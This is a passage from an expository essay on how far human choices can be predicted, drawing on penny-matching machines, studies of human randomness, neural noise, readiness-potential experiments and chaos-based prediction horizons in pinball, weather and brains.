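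SEER won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%. If every round had been a toss-up, the expected number of wins would have been about 4,898, with a typical deviation of

$$\sqrt{9{,}795\times 0.5\times 0.5}\approx 49.5$$

SEER won about 320 more rounds than expected by chance, a difference of 6.5 standard deviations. Luck alone would produce such a result less than once in ten billion series of that length. The players' choices clearly contained patterns, but SEER still lost nearly 47% of the rounds.

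Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, built a simpler machine at the same laboratory with about half as many relays (electrically operated switches). It used the same eight situations, seen from the human player's side. If the player had done the same thing the last two times a situation arose, the machine bet that the player would do it again. Otherwise, it chose at random. When the engineers connected the two machines, Shannon's beat SEER by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues recreated both in software and got an average score of 55.8 to 44.2 over ten games of 100 rounds. SEER's play followed regular patterns, which a rival machine could exploit.

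A newer program by Tian and colleagues beat 27 of 30 volunteers. Beating 90% of the volunteers doesn't require predicting 90% of their choices, because a small edge is enough to win a long game. A program that wins 55% of rounds will be ahead after 200 rounds about 91% of the time.

### The Aaronson oracle

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, describes a program that asks people to type "f" or "d" at random and guesses each key before they press it. Adam Pearce's *Aaronson Oracle*, a web version of the game, finds every earlier place where the person typed the same four keys as they just have, and guesses the key that most often came next. Suppose that someone has typed these 18 keys:

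d f f d f d f f d d f f d f d f f d

The last four keys are d f f d. That run occurred three times before. The next key was f the first time, d the second and f the third, so the program guesses f. The table continues the example for three guesses.

| Last four keys | Next key on earlier occasions | Guess | Key the person types |
|---|---|---|---|
| d f f d | f twice, d once | f | f |
| f f d f | d twice | d | f |
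| f d f f | d twice | d | d |

The program is right twice and wrong once, and adds each new key to its record. It learns quickly because there are only 16 possible runs of four keys, so after 100 keys each run has occurred about six times on average.

Pearce writes that the program is typically right around 70% of the time, but gives no data. The figure goes back to Aaronson's lecture, in which he recalled trying his program on a class at Berkeley and put its success rate at 70% to 80%, without saying how many students took part or how many keys they typed. Over 50 keys, luck alone commonly moves the score by seven percentage points in either direction. The program was right exactly 50% of the time against one student, who said he "just used his free will". The 70% figure is plausible, but it rests on a classroom anecdote. Even if the figure is accurate, forecasts made with 70% confidence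 and right 70% of the time explain only 16% of the variance in which key is pressed (R² = 0.16) when both keys are equally common.

### How random are human coin flips?

In *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) asked internet workers to imitate a fair coin by writing strings of eight flips, and told them not to use a real one. The researchers gave them 30 seconds per string and said they would be paid only if a computer couldn't confidently identify their strings as human-made. After removing people who kept repeating a string, the researchers had 21,975 strings from 471 people.

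The task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Seven flips have only 128 possible sequences, so the researchers could tabulate how often heads had followed each one in other strings. With enough data, no forecast based on those seven flips alone can do better than this table. They compared the table with two theories of how people misjudge chance. In the urn theory, people act as if they were drawing flips from an urn without putting them back, so each head makes another head less likely. In the fading-influence theory, every past flip makes the opposite result more likely on the next flip, and older flips have less effect.

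| Forecast of the eighth flip | Average squared error | Share of the achievable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.2500 | 0% |
| Urn theory | 0.2494 | 10% |
| Fading-influence theory | 0.2492 | 13% |
| Decision tree using known clues, such as the number of heads | 0.2443 | 93% |
| Lookup table | 0.2439 | 100% |

A forecaster who was 58% sure of every guess and right 58% of the time would get an error of 0.2439. That error corresponds to an R² of about 0.02, so nearly all of the variation remained unexplained. There were still real patterns in people's choices. They switched between heads and tails 52.7% of the time instead of 50%, and after tails, heads, tails they wrote heads 60% of the time. The decision tree's success suggests that psychologists had already found most of the useful clues but had combined them badly.

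Other versions of the analysis gave similar results. In the 2016 version of *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, which used 14,050 strings from 281 people, the lowest error was 0.2425. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best theory achieved 24% of the possible improvement. People also partly share these habits. When Kleinberg and colleagues used their table on strings that 28 Tufts University students had written for an earlier study, the error was 0.2325, equivalent to being right about 63% of the time.

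One possible reason Aaronson's much cruder program does better than the best possible table is that it learns from one person's key presses. The table pools everyone's strings, so if some people favor heads after a certain run and others favor tails, their habits cancel out. Pearce also asks people to type as fast as they can, which probably leaves less time to suppress a habit. A predictor given all 50 of a worker's strings, instead of just seven flips, might well beat 0.2439.

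### Card games, tennis serves and penalty kicks

People may try harder to be unpredictable against a real opponent. Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita studied a card game that Barry O'Neill introduced in 1987 in their paper *Using Big Data and Machine Learning to Uncover How Players Choose Mixed Strategies* (2022, revised 2025). Each player secretly chooses a king, an ace, a two or a three. The red player wins if both choose kings or if they choose two different number cards (the ace counts as a one), and the black player wins otherwise. The best strategy for both is to play the king 40% of the time and each of the other cards 20% of the time, in no predictable order. Red then wins 40% of the rounds.

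Students on an online course each found a partner and played 30 rounds, without supervision or pay. The analysis covered 2,589 pairs. The players came close to the ideal mix, with red players choosing the king 35% of the time. But they tended to avoid repeating their last choice. Red players chose the three in 19.8% of all rounds, but only 14.8% of the time when they had just played it.

Few opponents seem to have exploited these habits. Black players lost 41.9% of the rounds. A black player who chose the king every time would have lost only the 35% of rounds in which red also chose it. One who followed the forecasts of the researchers' best neural network, which used the history of play, would have lost 30.8%. Both lower figures assume that red doesn't react, but a real opponent who kept losing to kings would presumably start playing more of them.

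The network's forecasts were still far from certain. On a standard measure for probability forecasts, its error was only about 2% lower than that of a model based solely on how often people chose each card. When trained on fewer than 200 pairs, the network did worse than conventional models. It was still improving with more than 2,000, so some of its remaining error was probably learning error.

The direction of the bias depends on the game. Kleinberg and colleagues analyzed nearly 30,000 sequences of six throws from a Facebook version of rock-paper-scissors. Players switched throws 64% of the time, slightly less than the 67% expected if all three throws were equally likely each time. A predictor trained only on coin strings would have predicted too much switching.

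Professional athletes come closer to ideal play. In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders found that top tennis players won about as often when serving to the left as to the right, as the theory requires, but switched sides too often to be random. In 2003, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found no such dependence between successive penalty kicks by professional soccer players. However, a weak habit would be hard to detect in only 50 penalties, because a player who favored one side 58% of the time would not stand out from one who chose both sides equally often.

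### Practice and knowing the algorithm

People can learn to act more randomly. The psychologist Allen Neuringer reported in 1986 that people who received feedback from several statistical tests eventually produced sequences that passed those tests. Pearce also writes that practice brings people's input closer to random noise. But a sequence that passes the tests someone has practiced for can still contain a pattern that other tests would find.

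Knowing how a predictor works can help even more. Shannon's machine distinguishes eight situations and predicts that a player who has done the same thing twice in a row in one of them will do it again. In each situation, a player could therefore repeat their last choice twice, then switch twice, and so on. Half of the machine's predictions would then always be wrong and the other half would be random, so the player would win 75% of the rounds.

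Doing this means tracking eight separate histories while playing. According to the writer William Poundstone in Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014), Shannon was the only person tested who could beat his machine. Aaronson knew exactly how his own program worked and still couldn't beat it. Someone who could see each guess in advance could easily beat it by always pressing the other key. A predictor can guard against this by hiding its guesses and method, or by making some of its choices at random, as SEER did.

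### What a coin can protect

A person can act unpredictably without practice by flipping a coin. No rule for predicting fair coin flips from earlier ones can have an expected error below 0.25, however much data it has, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues forbade the workers to use a coin. Anyone who tosses a coin before each round of matching pennies and plays the result will break even on average against any machine that can't foresee the toss.

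Tossing a coin makes a person's choice unpredictable only if the predictor can't learn the result beforehand. If someone chose heads for each even digit of pi and tails for each odd one, their choices would look random, but a predictor that discovered the method could calculate every later one. Aaronson imagines a person basing a decision on the number of letters in their first-grade teacher's name, which a predictor with school records could also count. A physical toss is harder to predict, unless the predictor can measure the coin's motion or the hand that will throw it.

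A person can prevent near-certain prediction with much less randomness than an even mix of choices. If a man rolls a die each morning and takes the train to work on a six but drives otherwise, nobody can forecast his choice with more than 83% accuracy in the long run. Even a one-in-fifty chance of taking the train would limit accuracy to 98%.

Randomizing in this way makes people unpredictable only among options they are willing to take. If a woman tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants, nobody can predict with better than 50% accuracy which one she will go to, but her husband can still be fairly sure that she will eat at one of them. If she tosses a coin to decide whether to sell her house, she will probably ignore a result she dislikes, and her husband may be able to predict that.

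Obeying the coin can also mean taking the worse option. This is not a problem in matching pennies against an opponent who plays heads and tails equally often, because either choice then wins half the time. But someone deciding whether to marry or change jobs usually has a preference, and a fair coin would make them act against it half the time.

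## How much of a person's choice is noise in the brain?

People who face the same choice twice often choose differently, even when nothing relevant seems to have changed. Economists have studied this mostly with lotteries, because they can repeat a question exactly and pay people according to their answers. In 1994, John Hey and Chris Orme reported that when people chose between the two lotteries in each of 100 pairs, and did so again on another day, about a quarter of their answers changed.

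As with survey answers, a predictor can be right more often than people repeat themselves. If a person is equally uncertain about every pair, a switching rate of 25% means that they pick their favorite about 85% of the time, and a predictor who knows their favorites will be right that often. But if half the pairs are toss-ups and the person always makes the same choice in the other half, the switching rate is still 25%, and the predictor will be right only 75% of the time. At that switching rate, the maximum accuracy for a predictor who knows only a person's stable preferences is therefore between 75% and 85%, depending on how the uncertainty is spread across pairs.

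### Switching on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether such switching is accidental. They asked 80 students to make ten choices between lotteries, repeating each choice several times with other questions in between. In an easy question, students could have 85 tokens for certain or an equal chance of 12, 14, 16 or 96. In a hard one, the first lottery had a 75% chance of paying 38 tokens and a 25% chance of paying 77, while the second was equally likely to pay 16 or 94. On each of the four hard questions, between 39% and 51% of students gave different answers across three repetitions, compared with at most 6% on each of the other six. Overall, 90% of the students switched at least once.

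The researchers then told the students that they would ask seven of the questions three times in a row, and did so. 71% of the students still switched answers at least once. They could not gain by spreading their bets in the usual way, because the experiment paid out on only one randomly chosen round. Yet 79% of those who switched said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often mentioning hedging or diversification. In the first part of the experiment, 29% of the students had paid a small fee at least once to have a computer toss a coin for them.

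Explanations given afterwards can be rationalizations, and Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that they can't rule out that preferences change even between consecutive questions. But forgetting is unlikely to explain a different answer a few seconds later. Some switching probably has other causes, since 23% of the students switched only when the repetitions were far apart.

Deliberate switching doesn't make a person's next answer easy to predict. A predictor who knows that a student likes to hedge can expect her three answers to include both lotteries, but still has to guess which she will pick first. Her first pick may depend on habit, as people's made-up coin flips partly do. It may also depend on neural noise, the variation in brain activity between occasions when the outside situation is the same.

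### Where the noise comes from

*Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* distinguishes several reasons why a brain may respond differently to the same event. Its state may have changed in ways that nobody observed, or its networks may behave chaotically even though each cell follows fixed rules. There is also physical noise inside the cells, which begins with the ion channels, proteins in a nerve cell's membrane that open and close to control the flow of electric current. Heat constantly jostles these proteins, so the exact moment a channel opens is random.

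A thick nerve fiber has so many channels that their fluctuations mostly cancel out. But many fibers in the brain are less than a micrometer (a thousandth of a millimeter) across, and in these a few channels can make a difference. In fibers thinner than about 0.3 micrometers, a single channel that opens by chance can set off a nerve impulse without any input. Below about 0.1 micrometers, these stray impulses would be so frequent that the fiber would be useless for communication, and the thinnest fibers found in animals are about that size. Channel noise also shifts the timing of ordinary impulses, by up to a few milliseconds in long, thin fibers.

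The next source of noise is the synapse, the junction where one cell passes a signal to another by releasing packets of a chemical transmitter. Some synapses release at most one packet when an impulse arrives, and the probability of release is often low. The packets also vary in size and in where they open. As a result, the receiving cell's response to identical impulses typically varies by more than a fifth of its average strength. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* explains that too few molecules are involved for their randomness to average out. According to *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding*, synapses are the largest source of unpredictable fluctuations in a neuron, followed by ion channels.

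Most cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, also receive a constant stream of signals from thousands of synapses. Neuroscientists often call this background activity noise, but much of it carries information from other parts of the brain and looks random only to someone recording a single cell. A predictor that could record the rest of the brain could use this activity as data, but it could not use the opening of an ion channel as data before the channel opened.

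### Why averaging doesn't remove it all

A decision involves many neurons, and even a weak correlation in their noise limits how much of it cancels out, just as people's influence on one another limits how much individual surprises cancel out in crime statistics. Averaging over 10,000 independent neurons would reduce the noise to a hundredth of a single neuron's. With a correlation of just 0.01 between any two, it would fall only to about a tenth, the same as averaging over 100 independent neurons. Neurons that share inputs or feed signals back to one another do have correlated noise. Noise also builds up when a signal passes through a chain of cells, and a cell that is already close to firing can turn a tiny fluctuation into a full impulse.

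How much the remaining noise matters depends on how close the decision is. In a simple model, a person compares two options worth $v_A$ and $v_B$ to them, with noise of size $\sigma$ in the comparison, and chooses A with probability

$$P(A)=\Phi\left(\frac{v_A-v_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If A is better by a quarter of $\sigma$, the person chooses it 60% of the time. If it is better by $\sigma$, the figure is 84%, and near certainty (99%) requires a difference of about 2.3 times $\sigma$. On this model, noise may decide which of two similar apartments a couple rents but will almost never make them rent one they both hate.

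The noise can't be the same size for every comparison, though. In one question, Agranov and Ortoleva offered students either 17 tokens for certain or an equal chance of 17 and 18. The second option was better by only half a token on average, but it could never turn out worse, so just 6% of students switched. Students switched far more often on hard questions where the averages differed by 5 to 7 tokens. The difficulty of comparing the options seems to matter more than the difference in average payout.

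### Imprecise reasoning

*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) measured how much noise gets into decisions that combine several pieces of evidence. Participants watched between 2 and 16 striped patterns, at about three per second, and judged which of two or three "decks" they came from. Each deck favored a certain tilt, but the tilts varied so much that a single pattern was weak evidence. An ideal observer would work out how strongly each pattern supported each deck, add up the results and pick the deck with the highest total.

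People did worse than that, and the researchers considered three possible reasons. Participants could have misperceived the tilts, weighed the evidence imprecisely, or chosen a deck other than the one they thought most likely. The third kind of error would have been equally large regardless of the number of patterns, but the observed variability grew with every extra pattern. Misperception could have explained the variability only if participants couldn't distinguish tilts less than about 20 degrees apart, and a separate test showed that they could distinguish tilts 2.4 degrees apart. When the researchers fitted a model with all three sources of error, imprecise inference accounted for 89% of the variability in choices in one experiment and 96% in another.

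*Noise in Cognition*, a 2025 review, notes that such errors could also come from deterministic calculations. Someone who always gives too much weight to the last pattern will make mistakes that a predictor can learn to expect. To separate such biases from noise, Drugowitsch and colleagues secretly repeated each sequence later in a third experiment. A fixed bias should lead to the same choice both times, while noise should sometimes change it. Fixed biases accounted for about a third of the shortfall from ideal performance, and random variation accounted for the other two-thirds.

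The 89% and 96% are shares of the variability, so they don't mean that nearly all choices were random. Imprecise inference alone would have made people depart from the ideal choice in 13% of trials in the first experiment and 16% in the second. *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, by Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart, describes a later task in which ideal inference would have been right 87% of the time and people were right 77% of the time.

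Drugowitsch and colleagues conclude that this imprecision limits how predictable human choices can be in uncertain situations. That is right for a predictor who sees the same patterns and knows the person's habits. It is less clear that the limit holds for a predictor who can also record the person's brain, because almost anything that differed between the two showings, including a stray thought, counted as noise in the experiment. The researchers did check for lapses of attention and slowly changing biases, and neither explained the result.

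These percentages also don't carry over to decisions such as whether to accept a job. Someone who has a month to decide can go over the evidence many times, which may average out some of the noise. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, suggests that the brain balances precision against the energy it requires, so people might also be more precise when more is at stake. But when Agranov and Ortoleva multiplied the payoffs of one hard question by ten, half the participants still switched.

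### Reading a decision before the act

If some of the noise is visible in the brain before a person acts, a brain recording should improve the forecast. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reported an attempt to do this with a scanner that tracks blood flow. Participants watched a stream of letters and pressed a button with their left or right index finger whenever they felt the urge. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. A computer program trained on the scans could predict which finger they would use from activity near the front of the brain seven seconds before the reported decision. Since blood flow lags behind nerve activity, the information may have been there up to ten seconds before the decision.

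However, *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* puts the accuracy of these forecasts at only 55–60%, where guessing would get 50%. Even 60% corresponds to an R² of only about 0.04. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner. But in 2012, Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska reached similar accuracy without a scanner, in their own version of the task, by predicting each press from the person's earlier presses. People evidently fall into patterns when asked to press buttons spontaneously, as they do in matching pennies. Soon and colleagues had checked that their result did not come from activity left over from the previous trial, but a weak early signal could still reflect a leaning toward one side rather than a decision already made.

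Electrodes inside the brain give a much clearer signal. *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex* (Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman, 2011) reports recordings from 1,019 neurons in 12 epilepsy patients, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The patients watched a clock hand, pressed a key whenever they felt the urge, and then said where the hand had been when the urge began. On average, they placed the urge about 0.2 seconds before the key press. Many neurons in areas that prepare movement had begun to fire faster or slower well before the reported urge.

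| Recording | What it predicted | Time before the reported decision or urge | Accuracy (guessing = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scan | Left or right button | Up to 7 seconds | 55–60% |
| 512 neurons, pooled across patients | That a key press was coming | 1 second | Over 70% |
| 256 neurons, pooled across patients | That a key press was coming | 0.7 seconds | Over 80% |
| 37 neurons recorded together in one session | That a key press was coming | 0.5 seconds | 73% |
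| 512 neurons, pooled across patients | That a key press was coming | 0.5 seconds | Nearly 90% |

Fried and colleagues got the highest figures by combining neurons from different patients as if they had all been in the same head, so these figures don't show how well a program could read any one person's brain. The task was also easier than predicting a choice, because the program only had to distinguish activity just before the urge from activity a second or two earlier. The researchers tried to predict the choice between left and right in only three people, and their accuracy was well above chance.

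### A decision or a drift?

The gradual build-up before a movement was known long before these experiments. Electrodes on the scalp pick it up as the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that begins a second or so before people move of their own accord. Many researchers took its start as the moment when the brain decides. In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that it is mostly drifting noise. In their model, activity $x$ changes from one instant to the next by

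$$\Delta x=(I-kx)\,\Delta t+c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

The term $I$ is a weak, constant push toward moving, which comes from having agreed to press a button at some point. The term $kx$ is a leak that pulls the activity $x$ back down, and $c\,\xi$ is random noise. The person moves when $x$ crosses a threshold. When researchers align many recordings to the moment of movement and average them, they select the occasions when the noise drifted upward far enough. This produces a smooth rise whose start doesn't mark a decision.

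The three researchers tested this by interrupting people at random with a click and asking them to respond as fast as possible. The quickest responses tended to follow a drift that had started before the click. Since people couldn't have known the click was coming, the drift can't have been preparation for it. They responded faster when noise had already brought the activity close to the threshold, because it had less far to rise.

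If this account is correct, a forecaster who predicted a movement at the start of every upward drift would raise many false alarms, because most drifts fade before they reach the threshold. The accuracy of Fried and colleagues' program is little evidence of how often false alarms would occur, since every trial ended with a key press. The leak also limits how far ahead anyone could forecast, because the activity soon stops depending on its earlier level and depends instead on noise that has yet to occur.

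Researchers still disagree about how much of the brain activity before a movement is noise. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes an experiment by Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer in which earlier awareness of moving went with an earlier signal specific to the left or right hand, but not with an earlier readiness potential. That suggests that some of the preparation is more than a general drift. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022) predicted the animals' movements several seconds ahead from activity across the whole cortex, and argue that this activity has more structure than random noise would produce. Even if they are right, the forecast covers only seconds, and nobody has used a brain recording to predict what someone will decide a month later.

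### Chance built into the brain

Some noise has lasting effects because it occurs while the brain is growing. Genes don't specify every connection in the brain, and random events inside cells help determine which neurons connect. Animals with the same genes and upbringing can therefore end up with different brains and habits.

In 2020, Gerit Linneweber, Bassem Hassan and colleagues let fruit flies walk between two dark stripes that the flies could see but not reach. Some walked back and forth in nearly straight lines and others wandered, and each fly kept its own style when tested again later. The flies differed in this way even when they were almost genetically identical and had grown up in the same conditions. The researchers linked the difference to a group of neurons in the visual system whose wiring differs between the left and right sides of the brain. Flies with more lopsided wiring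 tended to walk straighter.

Mice show something similar, although the cause is harder to isolate. In 2013, Julia Freund, Gerd Kempermann and colleagues reported on 40 genetically identical mice that lived together for three months in one large enclosure full of tubes and toys. The mice differed more and more in how widely they explored. Their experiences within the enclosure varied, so a small initial difference may have grown because a bolder mouse found more to explore.

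Someone who knew only a fly's genes and upbringing could not predict how straight it would walk, so for them the variation is irreducible error. But examining the fly's wiring, or watching it walk once, makes its later walks easier to predict. The same presumably applies to people. A person's past behavior may be so useful for prediction partly because it reveals the results of chance events in the womb or in childhood, which no list of demographic facts would contain.

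## Does chaos set a physical limit for any predictor?

A chance event in one nerve cell matters little if its effects die out. In a chaotic system, small effects grow exponentially, until a difference too small to measure has changed the behavior of the whole system. Such a system can obey fixed laws and still eventually become impossible to predict, because nobody can measure its starting state exactly.

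If an error of size $\delta_0$ grows at a rate $\lambda$, its size after a time $t$ is $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches $\Delta$, the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. That happens at the prediction horizon:

$$t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

The Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Because the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, better measurement extends it very little. Instruments a thousand times more precise add ln 1,000, or about seven, Lyapunov times. If the Lyapunov time is one second, that is about seven seconds, and another seven would take another thousandfold improvement. Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that extra intelligence also brings diminishing returns here, since it can't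 recover information that chaos has made inaccessible.

The horizon can still be many Lyapunov times long. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems with only a few variables each. The best methods gave accurate forecasts for up to two dozen Lyapunov times, long enough for an error to grow by a factor of about 26 billion.

For fluids such as the atmosphere, the limit may be stricter than the formula implies. Palmer (2024) writes in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that there seems to be a fixed prediction horizon, however small the starting error. The usual explanation is that errors grow faster in small eddies than in large ones, so each gain in precision extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first improvement adds four days, the next two, the next one and so on, the total will never exceed eight. Selz and Craig write in *Can AI‐Based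 Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that in weather simulations, tiny errors affect even the largest planetary patterns after about two weeks. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) argues that no algorithm can, in general, work out its own prediction horizon.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out the horizon for a simplified pinball table. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm and at least $L$ = 5 cm from the others. Imagine two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance $d$ apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions, at least $d/R$ apart. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least $2d/R$ to each other. By the time they have crossed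 the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

$$d'=\frac{2L}{R}\,d=5d$$

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. The next table applies the horizon formula with 2 cm as the largest tolerable error, because with an error that large, one ball may hit a disk dead center while the other misses it.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
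|---|---|
| 1 millimeter | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometer | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometer | 10.4 |
| Diameter of an atom (0.1 nanometers) | 11.9 |

Heninger overstates the quantum limit in concluding that nobody, however intelligent, could predict more than 12 bounces because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. Under the principle, the more exactly an object's position is fixed, the less exact its speed must be, but the effect shrinks as the object gets heavier. For an 80-gram steel ball, a rough calculation puts the best attainable precision near 10⁻¹⁷ meters, which would allow about 22 bounces. Heat and imperfections in the table would probably spoil the forecast sooner. Either way, the number of predictable bounces is limited, and even 22 may take only a few seconds.

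Some people are still much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that experts catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to the flippers, so it spends little time where its motion is chaotic. Part of a system can be practically impossible to predict even when the rest is easy to predict, and the same may be true of a person.

### One extra spike

Researchers can't derive how small errors grow in the brain from a simple diagram, so they have disturbed neurons slightly and measured the effects. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from cells in the whisker area of living rats' cortex. They found that one extra spike (a nerve impulse) in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes in the cells that receive its signals. They calculated that this amplification makes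 the voltage inside cells fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to anything the rat senses.

London and colleagues infer that the cortex probably carries information mainly in how often neurons fire, because exact timing would be too unreliable. If that is right, much of what the amplification scrambles is detail that the brain doesn't use.

A simulation allows a cleaner test, because researchers can start it twice from the same state. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* did this with a model of 31,346 neurons from rat cortex. The two runs differed only in the random noise that entered after the restart. Within 20 milliseconds, the cells' voltages differed more than half as much as in two unrelated runs, and after about 400 milliseconds the shared start had no detectable effect. The researchers then removed the differences in noise and added a single spike to one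 run. The runs still diverged, though more slowly. Runs also diverged when they differed only by a tiny current that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a model of short-term memory whose output neurons follow fixed rules, yet their spikes look random even when no outside noise enters.

Sensory input can partly overcome the chaos in brain activity. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* reports that when a model of the cortex received signals recorded from a real animal's moving whiskers, the overall pattern of activity was almost identical in repeated runs, and a few neurons fired at nearly the same moments every time. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* reports similar reliability in living animals. While they felt for an object with their whiskers, more than 70% of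 the spikes in one layer of cortex were tied to the moment of touch, and the number of spikes after a touch varied about as little as is mathematically possible.

### From single cells to the whole brain

*Chaos in Humans* (2023), a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects evidence of chaos at every scale from molecules to societies. It finds both chaotic and regular behavior at nearly every one.

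| Scale | Evidence of chaos | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | Nerve fibers from squid and neurons from lobsters can fire chaotically | They can also fire steadily or rhythmically, and some of the squid experiments used unnatural conditions |
| Small networks | In one group of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds | Some chaotic neurons become regular when they join a network |
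| Vision | Human and salamander retinas respond chaotically to more than 15 flashes a second | Below nine flashes a second, every flash gets the same response |
| Smell | The smell center of a rabbit's brain is normally chaotic | It settles into a repeating pattern when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned |
| Whole brain | During an epileptic seizure, uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds | A seizure is not normal brain activity |

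The evidence for chaos is weakest for the healthy brain as a whole. Researchers usually study it with EEG, in which each electrode on the scalp records the combined electrical activity of millions of neurons. Some studies of normal EEG report signs of chaos, but others show that certain kinds of noise produce the same signs. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014) points out that no definite test for chaos exists for biological data with so many fluctuating variables. The neuroscientist Taro Toyoizumi says in RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) that a butterfly effect in the brain "is still a debate."

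Chaos in the brain matters to a predictor mainly if it forms an unbroken chain from molecules to behavior. In a computer, the chain breaks because the jostling of atoms inside a chip almost never flips a bit, so two computers can run a program identically even though their atoms move differently. AI Impacts thinks the brain has no such reliably stable level, since even single neurons can be chaotic. But its survey also found that they often aren't, so the chain may hold only in some parts of the brain and some of the time.

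### Would a copy of a brain stay in step?

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) claims that, where the brain is chaotic, even a copy of a person's brain as accurate as physics allows would stop matching the original's behavior within about a second.

That figure seems to be the Lyapunov time rather than the horizon. If the copy starts with an error of one part in a billion, the error must double about 30 times before the copy and the original have nothing in common. This takes 0.15 to 0.3 seconds at the rate measured in guinea pig neurons and 9 to 15 seconds at the rate measured in seizures. A better copy wouldn't help for long, because new noise constantly enters both brains. The simulated runs of rat cortex diverged almost immediately even though they began in exactly the same state. The claim is therefore probably right for exact patterns of neural activity, give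 or take some seconds.

Nobody has been able to test on a whole brain whether chaos limits prediction. In 2023, AI Impacts noted that no simulation yet behaved like the worm *C. elegans*, although the animal has only 302 neurons and biologists had mapped their connections by 1986. This failure is weak evidence for chaos, because a map of connections doesn't give their strengths, and AI Impacts partly attributes the failure to a lack of funding. The simulated rat cortex can't answer the question either, because it represents a typical patch of tissue rather than the brain of a particular rat whose behavior it could have predicted.

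### Different spikes, same decision

The argument is weakest in its step from neural activity to action, because many patterns of activity can lead to the same act. If someone asks a woman and her copy what their name is, both will presumably give the same answer, even if almost none of the spikes in their brains match by then. Exactly ten out of 100 neurons can fire in about 17 trillion different combinations, and a cell that responds only to the number of spikes will respond the same way to all of them.

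Models of neural networks show this kind of stability. Toyoizumi and Yu Terada built a chaotic network that estimates an object's location from visual and auditory input. Its neurons fire irregularly, but the share of time each one spends firing gives a nearly optimal estimate of the probabilities of the object's possible locations. In *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, a network's representation of a stimulus likewise stays stable while its spikes vary widely. Researchers designed these models to compute reliably, so they show only that chaos and reliable output can coexist. The rabbits' response to familiar smells suggests that the two coexist in real brains too.

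In physics, an attractor is a state that a system tends to return to. A marble in a bowl will come to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, even if it gets a small push. Habits and strong reasons seem to work similarly. A man who is allergic to peanuts will turn down a peanut butter sandwich whether or not a particular synapse releases its transmitter.

Small differences in neural noise can tip a close decision, and chaos makes this noise much harder to predict. A scan might reveal the noise at one moment, but it would be out of date within seconds, so a predictor couldn't use it to tell how a close decision will go tomorrow.

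Small differences also accumulate. Suppose a person and a copy in identical surroundings each make 100 independent choices a day, and each choice has a 99% chance of matching. The chance that all their choices match is about 37% for one day and less than one in 1,000 for a week. Most of the differences, such as which cup to use, would have no lasting effect. But a copy that leaves home a minute later may miss a train, and from then on its surroundings will differ too.

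### Weather, climate and character

Atmospheric simulations forecast the weather fairly well for a few days. Heninger and Johnson note that after about ten days, the simulations do worse than past averages for the same place. Those averages remain useful however far ahead one looks. For example, we can't predict whether it will rain in Chicago on a particular day next July, but we can be practically certain that it won't snow that day, even though the weather is chaotic.

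A person's habits can support the same kind of forecast. A friend may not know what a woman will say at dinner in three weeks but still be sure that she won't throw her plate at the waiter.

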